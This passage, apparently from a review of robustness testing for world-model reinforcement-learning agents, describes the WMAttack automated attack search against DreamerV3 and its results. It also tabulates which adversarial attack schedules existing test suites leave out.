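*WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of weak tests by automating the search for a strong attack. The program starts from settings that worked on similar tasks, tries them on the agent and uses the results to propose better ones. It chooses among several attack methods and sets the perturbation budget and the number of steps.

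Against DreamerV3, the search found attacks with an average normalized reward drop of 1.034 on 26 Atari games and 0.682 on 20 control tasks. The better of the two simpler search methods reached 0.497 and 0.352. Guo and colleagues score attacks without penalizing larger perturbations, so part of the gain may come from choosing a larger budget, although all three search methods had the same options. The best attack method differed between the Atari games and the control tasks, so testing with only one method could easily overstate an agent's robustness.

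### Which attack schedules the tests leave out

| Tests | Schedules included |
|---|---|
| Liu, Deng and colleagues | Every step, or every step of some episodes |
| Li, Lv and colleagues | Every step |
| Venkatesh and colleagues | Every step, but trained attackers may leave an observation unchanged |
| RoAd-RL | Every step |
| ARB4WM | Every frame, half of the episode, or every second, fourth or sixth frame |

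None of these tests includes the strategically timed, value-triggered or multi-objective attack. WMAttack's main results compare attack methods rather than schedules.

In theory, a test against the strongest possible attacker that can strike at every step would cover all of them, because that attacker could choose a perturbation of zero whenever striking would not help. But trained attackers only approximate the strongest one, and their reward does not encourage them to strike rarely. The tests therefore do not measure how much damage an attacker limited to five well-timed strikes could do to a hardened agent.
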